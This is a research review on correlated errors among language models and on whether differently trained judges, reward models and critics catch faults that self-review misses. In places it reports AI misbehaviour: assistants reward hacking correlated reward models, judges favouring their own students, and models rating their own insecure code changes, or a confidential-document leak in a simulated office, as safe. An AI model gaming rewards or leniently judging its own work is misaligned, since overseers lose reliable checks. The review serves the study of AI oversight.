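*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The data covered more than 350 models, including 349 that each answered 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 that each answered 14,042 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, matched more often than random guessing would predict.

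Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which pairs of models matched most. On HELM, having the same developer raised the matching rate by 2.2 percentage points. The rate rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer added 6.6, and a shared architecture added 7.6. None of these figures isolates the effect of training data, which tends to vary with both developer and architecture.

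Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Anyone who had paired them as an independent generator and critic would in effect have used the same model for both roles, at least on questions of this kind.

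### Judges that resemble the models they mark

Matching errors matter for oversight because a judge without an answer key may accept any mistake it would have made itself. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 out of 100 questions and another model is wrong on 40, with 15 in common. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it marks the model correct on the 55 questions they both got right, plus any on which they gave the same wrong answer. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the 15 questions they both missed, that adds nine, and the model scores 64 instead of the correct 60. If they did so on only a third of those 15, the model would score exactly 60.

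Kim and colleagues simulated models judging one another by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated models that were more accurate. But no model in the simulation read another's answer and assessed it.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam in 14 subjects, once with the multiple-choice options and once in free text. Nine judge models read the free-text answers and marked them right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the CAPA between each judge and each model.

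All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation comes from accuracy, since better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. The correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

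Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*, after the tendency of human recruiters to favor candidates like themselves. The name suggests a preference for familiar answers, but shared gaps in knowledge would produce the same pattern, because a judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any model. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two causes. Rewriting answers in a neutral style might correct for the preference, but not for the gaps in knowledge. All nine judges were also open models that are now well behind the frontier, and similarity affected the smaller ones' marks more.

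*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Judges were more likely to approve too much of a model's work if the two tended to fail on the same MMLU-Pro questions, and the same was true on a separate mathematics benchmark. Some models without a common ancestor also tended to fail together. The tendency was more common between two closed models than between a closed and an open one.

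### What a weaker model can add

Goel and colleagues also tested whether differences between models help when one trains another. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a small model learns a task and labels new examples, and a larger model then trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model often ends up better at the task than the small one. The usual explanation is that the larger model already had the knowledge and only needed the labels to identify the task.

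Four small models supervised three larger ones on 15 language tasks. The larger models began at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points, finishing 3.3 points above their supervisors. They gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between the gain and CAPA, a measure of similarity, was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

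To see whether the students had learned anything new, Goel and colleagues also trained each larger model on the correct labels. On test questions that this version got wrong but the small supervisor got right, the student trained by the supervisor was right 42% of the time. So a weaker model may be able to supply knowledge that a stronger one lacks, which is what a differently trained critic would have to do. But part of the 42% is probably chance, since two training runs of the same model can also disagree on borderline questions. Goel and colleagues also say that their results show correlation, not causation. Testing for causation would require making one model less similar to another without making it less capable, and there is no established way to do that.

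### Whether better models share more errors

If models become more alike as they improve, a second model will be less useful when people have to rely on it most. Goel and colleagues looked for this trend in 130 models, using MMLU-Pro and the reasoning tasks in Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

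*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) extended the comparison to recent frontier models. Each judge chose the better response in each of 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The fourth column of the table shows how many independent judges each group is equivalent to, calculated with the formula for correlated panels.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
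|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Among the frontier models, sharing a developer made almost no difference to the correlation. Pairs from different developers averaged 0.42, and pairs of Gemini models averaged 0.40.

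A higher correlation doesn't mean more joint errors, though. By the formula for joint misses, two frontier judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs, with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on 4.8%, so the second would still disagree with about 40% of the first one's errors. Two of the small models are both wrong on about 16% of pairs. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, assumes this pattern, in which errors peculiar to one model disappear faster than shared ones as AI improves. Joint errors can then become rarer even as they make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

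A low correlation may simply mean that a model is guessing, so it isn't enough to make the model a good partner for a judge. The small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier ones. One of them would disagree with roughly 55% of a frontier judge's errors, but also with about a third of its correct verdicts. A coin toss has zero correlation with any judge and would disagree with half of the judge's errors.

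The rise in correlation could also come partly from mistakes in the answer key. If 4% of the labels are wrong, every judge that gets those pairs right appears to make the same error. This hardly affects weak judges. Two judges that err independently on 35% of pairs would show a correlation of about 0.01. But two that err independently on 4% of pairs would show a correlation of 0.46, because about half their apparent errors would be mistakes in the key.

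Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this for their main group of small open models, where flipping labels should make little difference anyway. They also adjusted the frontier results for how hard each pair was for the small models, and the correlation stayed at about 0.47. This is evidence against shared difficulty as an explanation, though the pairs that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for frontier models.

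GPT, Claude and Grok agreed with the labels in a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. A few wrong labels could not explain this. The three models may share a mistaken view of which response is better, or a defensible one that differs from the labels. Wrong labels are less likely to explain the trend in Goel and colleagues, because models that get around half the questions wrong make many real errors.

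Evidence from programming goes against the trend. In the study of 12 code-writing models by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models had more distinctive failures. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80 on a scale where 0 means independence, while two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, scored 2.40. This score measures whether faulty programs for the same problem fail the same tests, not how often both models write a faulty program in the first place, so the result may be compatible with the trend. Ron and colleagues found that changing the coding tool made surprisingly little difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different tools.

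### Wrong options that attract everyone

CAPA assumes that unrelated models are equally likely to get every question wrong and to choose each wrong option. In real exams, some questions are harder than others and some wrong options are more tempting. If four-option questions divide like the easy and hard bugs in the Eckhardt–Lee example, with error rates of 10% and 50%, two models that otherwise err independently have a CAPA of 0.11. If each question also has one tempting wrong option that every erring model chooses, their CAPA rises to 0.29. Two models might therefore look quite similar merely because the same questions are hard and the same wrong options are tempting for both.

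In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for how tempting each wrong answer was. They had 38 models answer ten benchmarks five times each, and estimated temptingness from the mistakes of the 36 models outside the pair being compared. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. So tempting options don't fully explain the shared mistakes, but the excess is fairly modest. It may still partly reflect question difficulty, because the correction uses each model's overall error rate.

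The same study suggests a way to choose a critic when developers keep their training data secret. Tieman and Markou collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how much each pair of models' texts had in common, beyond the frequency of individual characters. The pairs with the least in common shared about half as much excess error on the benchmarks as those with the most (0.086 against 0.167). Similarity in meaning made no difference on its own. The link between textual difference and shared error is weak (a rank correlation of about −0.22 after controls), and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way improves a panel or a review.

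Other studies report striking figures but do not correct for some wrong options being more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so this figure does not show that the group nearly always knew the answer.

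*ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, found that models were close to guessing in Amharic, yet more than half of their wrong answers fell on each question's most popular wrong option. If six models guessed at random among three wrong options, the most popular one would get 54% of their answers on average, rather than a third, because random guesses rarely spread evenly.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of multiple-choice questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions required the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond general ability was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model. Little pattern remained when Ali credited models only for questions they got right however the options were arranged. This weakens the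 idea that models' errors come from separate gaps in knowledge that a critic with the right training could fill, though an exam may be too crude to reveal such gaps.

### From exam answers to reviews

Tasks without fixed answer options avoid some of these problems, but errors on them are harder to define. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and counted the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. But a careless human rating makes both models appear to make the same mistake. If human ratings are as noisy as the models' ratings, even unrelated models' errors will correlate at 0.5.

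Forecasting has a similar problem, because everyone is wrong together when something unlikely happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the human figures come from earlier research, not from the same questions. On the 500 calculation prompts of *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at only about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most of the other four models, so the correlation depends on the task and on which models are compared.

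Studies of models acting as judges come closer to real review. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how language models and another kind of automatic judge mark work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one judge of the other kind, and using more expensive language models did not solve the problem. Shared training could explain this, but so could conventions left out of the criteria or disagreement among human markers. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that averaging judgements from several providers' models works better than running one judge repeatedly, and that some model families give very similar judgements.

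Even a perfect measure of how often two models give the same wrong answers wouldn't show how well one reviews the other's work. A model may catch a mistake in another's code that it would have made itself, or miss one that it would never have made. Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity may matter even where checking a solution is easier than finding one, but they did not test this. Testing it would require giving two reviewers the same faulty work and comparing which faults each one misses, as Song did on a small scale. The leaderboard studies also compare whole models, so they can't show whether data, size or fine-tuning explains why some pairs share few mistakes.

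## What changes when only the critic's training is varied

The most reliable way to test whether different data makes a critic more useful is to change one part of training and keep the rest the same. Because training a large language model from scratch is expensive, much of the controlled evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers, small language models and the cheaper second stage of training.

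### Photographs and loan records

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what a photograph shows. They paired one typical model, ResNet-50, with increasingly different models. The most similar was the same network trained again from different random starting values, followed by networks with different training settings, architectures, training objectives and, finally, training data. Most comparisons used only models that were right on 74% to 78% of the images, so that a partner couldn't look useful just by being more accurate.

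For each pair, the researchers counted the images that exactly one of the two models got right. The count rose at every step and was highest when the models were trained on different data. Combining the two models' predictions also helped more when their training data differed. ResNet-50 alone was right 76.5% of the time, and ALIGN, trained on a separate and much larger collection of images, was right 75.5% of the time. Together they reached 83.4%.

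CLIP, another model with its own training data, did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects but worse on nature. When only one of them was right, it tended to be the more confident of the two, so the combined prediction was often correct. Different images were hard for the two models, which is Littlewood and Miller's condition for a mixed pair to do well. Combining ResNet-50 with even a much weaker version of CLIP, which was right only 63.3% of the time, raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%.

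However, the pairs whose errors differed most usually differed in training objective as well as data, and the new datasets were far larger than ImageNet. So the study supports the idea that very different training produces different errors, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the data.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, isolated the data more cleanly, though with much simpler models. They used loan and census records to train models that each predicted something different about a person, such as whether the person had a job or health insurance. In one condition, all the models learned from the same sample of people. In the other, each learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same source. The researchers then divided the share of people on whom every model failed by the share they would expect if the failures were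 independent. (For two reviewers who each miss 30% of bugs and both miss 19.5%, this ratio would be 19.5/9, or about 2.2.)

Models trained on data from the same people generally failed together more often, although error rates in the two conditions were nearly identical. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples from the same source are much alike. If the same holds for language models, two developers who each collect a huge sample of the web may benefit little from collecting different pages, and would need different kinds of text instead.

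Bommasani and colleagues also tested what happens when models share a base model instead of a dataset, with mixed results. Image models trained from scratch on a collection of celebrity photographs shared more failures than models built on CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the photographs. On text, a method that left 99.92% of the base model's parameters unchanged produced about as many shared failures as one that adjusted all of them. So two critics built on one base model won't necessarily fail together, and the number of parameters they share doesn't predict whether they will.

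### Repeating the pretraining

Developers who fine-tune an assistant on human feedback usually train a *reward model* first. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. The assistant then learns to write answers that score well. A reward model is much like a verifier, except that it gives a score instead of a verdict. Its mistakes are harmful because training pushes the assistant towards answers that are scored too highly. *Reward hacking* is when the assistant learns to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task better.

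If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several should make hacking harder. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining a small language model, T5, five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five runs used the same body of web text and differed only in their random seed. The seed set the network's starting values and also determined which part of the text each run saw, because no run got through all of it. The researchers then fine-tuned each of the five models five times on the same human preferences, again changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models for each task and size, five from each pretraining run.

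On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. For example, the largest ones agreed with people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when each had to pick the best of 64 summaries. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models from different runs.

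A reward model also overrates the summaries it picks, because its scoring errors partly determine its choices. By the model's own scores, the best of 64 summaries was 2.21 points better than a random one. The improvement averaged 1.96 points (about 11% less) when scored by other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points (about 24% less) when scored by reward models from different runs. A company that checks a generator with a model closely related to the reward model used to train it will therefore tend to get too favorable a result.

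Averaging five reward models improved the choice of answers, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen answer to one from the original system.

| Who picks the answer | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five from one pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

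When Eisenstein and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 as the evaluator instead, single reward models again did significantly worse than groups of five on both tasks. Groups from different pretraining runs still beat groups from a single run on summaries, but on dialogue the difference was not statistically significant. The gain from new pretraining is real but fairly small. It might be larger with different bodies of text, which they did not test. They also could not separate the effect of seeing different pages from that of different starting values.

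All five reward models shared some mistakes. An assistant trained to be helpful began writing about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries rewarded for quality doubled in length, while those rewarded for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Averaging the reward models' scores couldn't prevent this, since all five scored these answers highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the answers so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

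The preference data may be part of the cause. Evaluations with the larger T5 reward model, which was trained on the same preferences as the small ones, showed less reward hacking than evaluations with PaLM 2, which was not trained on them. This is weak evidence, because PaLM 2 differs from the T5 models in almost every other way too, but it suggests that a bigger evaluator may be too lenient if it was trained on the same examples as the smaller models.

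Researchers have since mostly looked for cheaper ways to build a group of reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including putting multiple scoring layers on a shared network and fine-tuning small add-on modules. These methods save money by sharing the pretraining, so they lose the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment.

### Language models trained on different text

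*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which pairs of small language models share an architecture and training procedure but learn from two different bodies of text. Only the text and the vocabulary learned from it differ. Each model sees only tens of millions of words, whereas frontier models train on hundreds of billions or more. On five benchmarks, changing the text changed what a model was relatively good at, rather than simply making it better or worse overall. Ranking the models on a grammar test alone would have given a clear but incomplete picture.

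This is roughly what a differently trained critic needs, but it doesn't yet show that such a critic would help. We can't tell from a benchmark total whether two models miss the same questions. The effect may also be larger in models this small, because the peculiarities of one source make up so much of what they learn, whereas a large model trained on most of the web has probably seen some of almost every kind of source.

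*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that models trained on different text go through the same phases during pretraining, measured by how closely their predictions follow simple patterns, such as which word usually comes after the last few. But two models could learn the patterns of language in the same order and still end up knowing different facts about public holidays, so this is only a weak argument against differently trained critics.

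### When the generator has learned from its judge

Developers often train one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher), so a critic and a generator can be linked even if they come from different companies. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* cites evidence that a student's output often carries identifiable traces of its teacher. If the critic was the generator's teacher, it may be reviewing text similar to its own.

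In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favor students trained on the judges' own answers. They gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then fine-tuned a copy of one base model on each set of answers. The students differed only in which model wrote their training answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the students in pairs on two sets of open-ended questions. The experiment varies the generator's training instead of the critic's, but it isolates the link between the two well.

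Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when teacher $j$ is the judge, and let $A_i$ be the average of student $i$'s results from the two teachers. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{11}-A_1}{A_1}+\frac{W_{22}-A_2}{A_2}\right)$$

Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each pick their own student 60% of the time. Each student then wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other does, for an average of 50%. The leakage score is the 10-point gap between 60% and that average, divided by the average, which gives 10/50, or 20%.

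With Mistral 7B as the base model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. Li and colleagues then weakened the link between the judges and the training answers step by step:

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model that had been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
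| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who wants an independent critic. One of the judge's student models generated the answers used to train a second student, and the judge favored the second almost as much as the first. So a developer's critic could pick up another model's habits from a public dataset, even if the developer had never used that model.

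The fall in the last two rows fits the idea that closer relatives are more biased, but it could also reflect differences in the judges' ability. The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were much weaker, and a judge that picked at random would have a leakage score of zero.

A low score doesn't prove that two judges are unbiased, either. GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1% with one base model and 1.7% with another, while all pairs with Gemini scored between 16% and 28%. GPT-4o and Llama may have no bias towards their students, or they may prefer similar answers, in which case both would favor the same student and the score would still be near zero. A company that paired them because they come from different developers might gain little variety in their judgments.

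The score depended heavily on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when the student copied the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% when it learned from the teacher's choices between two answers. A model that saw a few of the teacher's answers in its prompt, with no training, scored −2.7%. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with text from other sources, the bias shrank in line with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which it clearly vanished.

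Some of the bias comes from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but for Llama and Gemini it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming. A judge may therefore be less biased when asked whether two payroll functions give the right totals than when asked which is better code.

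The leakage score shows that judges disagree, but not which of them is wrong. To find out, Li and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a known student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. Wrong verdicts in the student's favor were 17.8 percentage points more common than wrong verdicts against it. Paraphrasing the answers did not help. Measuring the bias on a separate set of examples and correcting for it worked best, reducing the gap to 7.3 points. This correction requires knowing that the judge and student are related, but judges asked to recognize their own students' answers did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

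### Teaching a critic to find faults

A developer can also keep the same base model and fine-tune the critic differently. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models to write critiques by training them on critiques written by people. The models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. The researchers' measurements also suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, which is a reason to think better training could get them to include it.

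*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code written by ChatGPT. The two models started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of one partly trained model. CriticGPT differed in the examples and rewards it received afterwards.

To train CriticGPT on bugs whose location was known, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They tested each bug on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. Then they rated several critiques of the altered code without knowing their source. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

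Contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, and in over 80% on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. McAleese and colleagues say these reviewers were typical of the contractors OpenAI used but not the best available. The inserted bugs resemble the training data and are unlike the bugs models usually make, so the 63% figure is the better guide to real use.

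Neither percentage isolates the effect of the fault-finding data, because both compare a model with people. Comparing CriticGPT with the production version of ChatGPT doesn't isolate it either, because ChatGPT had received more fine-tuning and CriticGPT normally searched through 28 candidate critiques before choosing one. So the researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on a similar scale to CriticGPT and turned off CriticGPT's search. In that comparison, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on naturally occurring bugs. This is good evidence that training on faults turns the same base model into a better critic.

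The effect can be large. By extrapolating from smaller models, McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining to catch as many of the inserted bugs as CriticGPT did. The known bugs seem to have been essential, since critics trained only on critiques of unaltered code did far worse, at least according to GPT-4's automatic evaluation. The researchers suspect that contractors couldn't rate critiques consistently without a known bug to check them against.

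CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims identified more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques instead of writing their own from scratch, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

CriticGPT was useful outside programming too. It reviewed mostly non-code ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because CriticGPT chose which answers people looked at again and may have persuaded some of those people.

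These results fit the view that a generator often has the knowledge to find a fault but does not use it. Contractors were asked for bugs that the existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. If the critic caught a bug in the other two attempts, it can find that bug, and training on such examples should make it do so more reliably. This training would help less when the critic lacks the knowledge it needs, such as the rule on Sunday holidays.

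Later methods of training critics have reduced the need for human ratings. In 2025, Zhihui Xie and colleagues trained a code critic by rewarding it when its feedback led a fixed generator to produce a correct revision. The critic also helped generators stronger than the one it had trained with. This reward does little to encourage the critic to invent bugs, since a false complaint doesn't help the generator fix anything. However, it requires tests that check whether the revision is correct, and much of the work that needs scalable oversight has no such tests.

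### One critic trained on everything, or several

If different data helps, a company could put all of it into one critic. With two bodies of text, A and B, it could train one critic on each and have both review the payroll function, or it could train a single critic on A and B together. The single critic is cheaper to run and raises only one set of false alarms. If it also finds everything the other two would find between them, the company has no reason to keep two.

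Some evidence favors pooling. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jeremy Nixon and others, which found that a group of networks trained on random subsets of a dataset was no more accurate than one network trained on all of it. Each network in the group saw fewer examples and gained no special expertise from its subset. Bommasani and colleagues' result with the celebrity photographs also favors pooling, if they are right that CLIP's broader training protected models from the quirks of a narrow dataset.

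Pooling training data should work best when critics miss bugs because they lack knowledge. If dataset A explains that Sunday holidays move to Monday and dataset B explains how part-time contracts work, a critic trained on both can learn both rules. It could then find a bug that affects part-time staff only when a holiday moves, which a critic trained on only one dataset would not understand. This assumes that the model is large enough and that each rule appears often enough in the combined text for the model to learn it.

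Pooling the training data works less well when one dataset contains false claims. Suppose A consists mostly of old payroll guides that state a rule since repealed, while B is up to date. Critics trained separately on A and B will contradict each other about any code that depends on the rule, and the judge can then look up the law. A single critic trained on both may repeat whichever version is more common.

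Suppose A contains false information that matters in 10% of cases, and B contains false information that matters in a different 10%. The separate critics are each wrong in 10% of cases but never in the same case, so their disagreement flags all 20% of cases in which one of them is mistaken. If A is much larger and the pooled critic always learns A's version, it is also wrong in 10% of cases, but the judge no longer gets a warning.

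A more capable model might learn that the old guides are out of date, or at least report that its sources conflict, and then one pooled critic would beat two separate ones. Li and colleagues' mixing experiment is less encouraging, because other text diluted the teacher's influence on a student but never clearly removed it. But that experiment concerned a preference the student had copied, and other text may correct a factual error more easily.

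Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues raise a further doubt about pooling. Image models trained in different ways learned overlapping sets of features, but neither set contained the other, and combining the sets worked better than using either alone. The researchers note that no existing method had found all of these features, and ask why ordinary training had not. If language models are similar, adding data to one critic's training may not make it notice everything that a separately trained critic would.

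A direct test would start from one base model and train one critic on A, one on B and one on both. All three would review the same faulty programs, and one review from each of the separate critics would be compared with two reviews from the pooled critic. None of the image or reward-model studies includes this test. Until someone runs it, pooling seems the better default for ordinary gaps in knowledge, and separate critics seem worthwhile mainly where there is reason to distrust one of the sources.

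The case for a separate critic is stronger when the critic's scores also train the generator. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their human preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half. They used one to train an assistant and the other to measure its progress. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as training moved the assistant further from its starting point. Pooling the data would probably have given the researchers a somewhat better reward model, but they would have had no second one with which to detect the gap. Eisenstein and colleagues think that even this check understated the problem, because both reward models had the same pretraining.

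## Whether a second model finds faults that self-review misses

Developers seldom deliberately train a critic differently from the generator. Most experiments on review give the generator's work to an existing second model and compare its findings with the generator's own. How much the second model can add depends on why self-review misses faults. If a model reviews badly mainly because it is still in the conversation where it did the work, a new session would be a simpler fix than a second model.

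### Asking a model to check again

Several research teams reported in 2023 that models became more accurate when they criticised their own answers and tried again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that some of these gains depended on outside help. The experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so it could not change an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Much of the second gain could have come from guessing. Each question has five options, and a model told that its answer is wrong can rule one out. With two retries, picking at random among the remaining options would have brought the score to about 88%.

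When Huang and colleagues stopped supplying the correct answers, the gains disappeared:

| Model and task | First answer | After one self-review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

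After reviewing its work, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than the reverse. GPT-4 Turbo's mathematics score fell 3.5 points when the prompt told it to report any serious problems, but only half a point when the prompt asked it to verify its answer. A model told to find faults may therefore report some that don't exist.

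These models are long out of date, and later research has looked more closely at which step fails. A 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, which Song cites, attributed the failure to difficulty finding errors rather than fixing them. Tsui's results with planted errors suggest the same, since models often left errors they were able to fix.

### Easier on its own work

Models may miss some errors in self-review because they prefer their own writing. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and they linked this ability to its preference for that writing. Another team suggested a simpler mechanism: models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and their own text is predictable to them. The preference can also be justified, because a strong model's answers may be better than the alternatives.

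Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided this ambiguity by keeping the work the same and changing only how it was presented to the model. In the neutral version, the work appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the second, it appeared as the model's own previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply. The researchers also varied the work's actual source and tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

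One test used code changes meant to fix real software bugs. The model rated how likely each change was to be correct, and the project's own tests showed which ones worked. In the neutral version, a working change had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a failing one. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated its own previous message and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. (The paper's text and one of its captions are inconsistent about which model gave these ratings.) The drop came mostly from more generous ratings of failing changes, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

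Presenting another model's code as the rater's own made no difference, and the figure stayed at 99%. The effect therefore depended on the model rating code it had actually written, not on the format alone.

The bias also affected safety judgments. Khullar and colleagues hid comments in code that led models to write insecure changes. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a change when it was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the action in a new conversation, but 0 after taking the action itself. The reverse also happened, but five to ten times less often.

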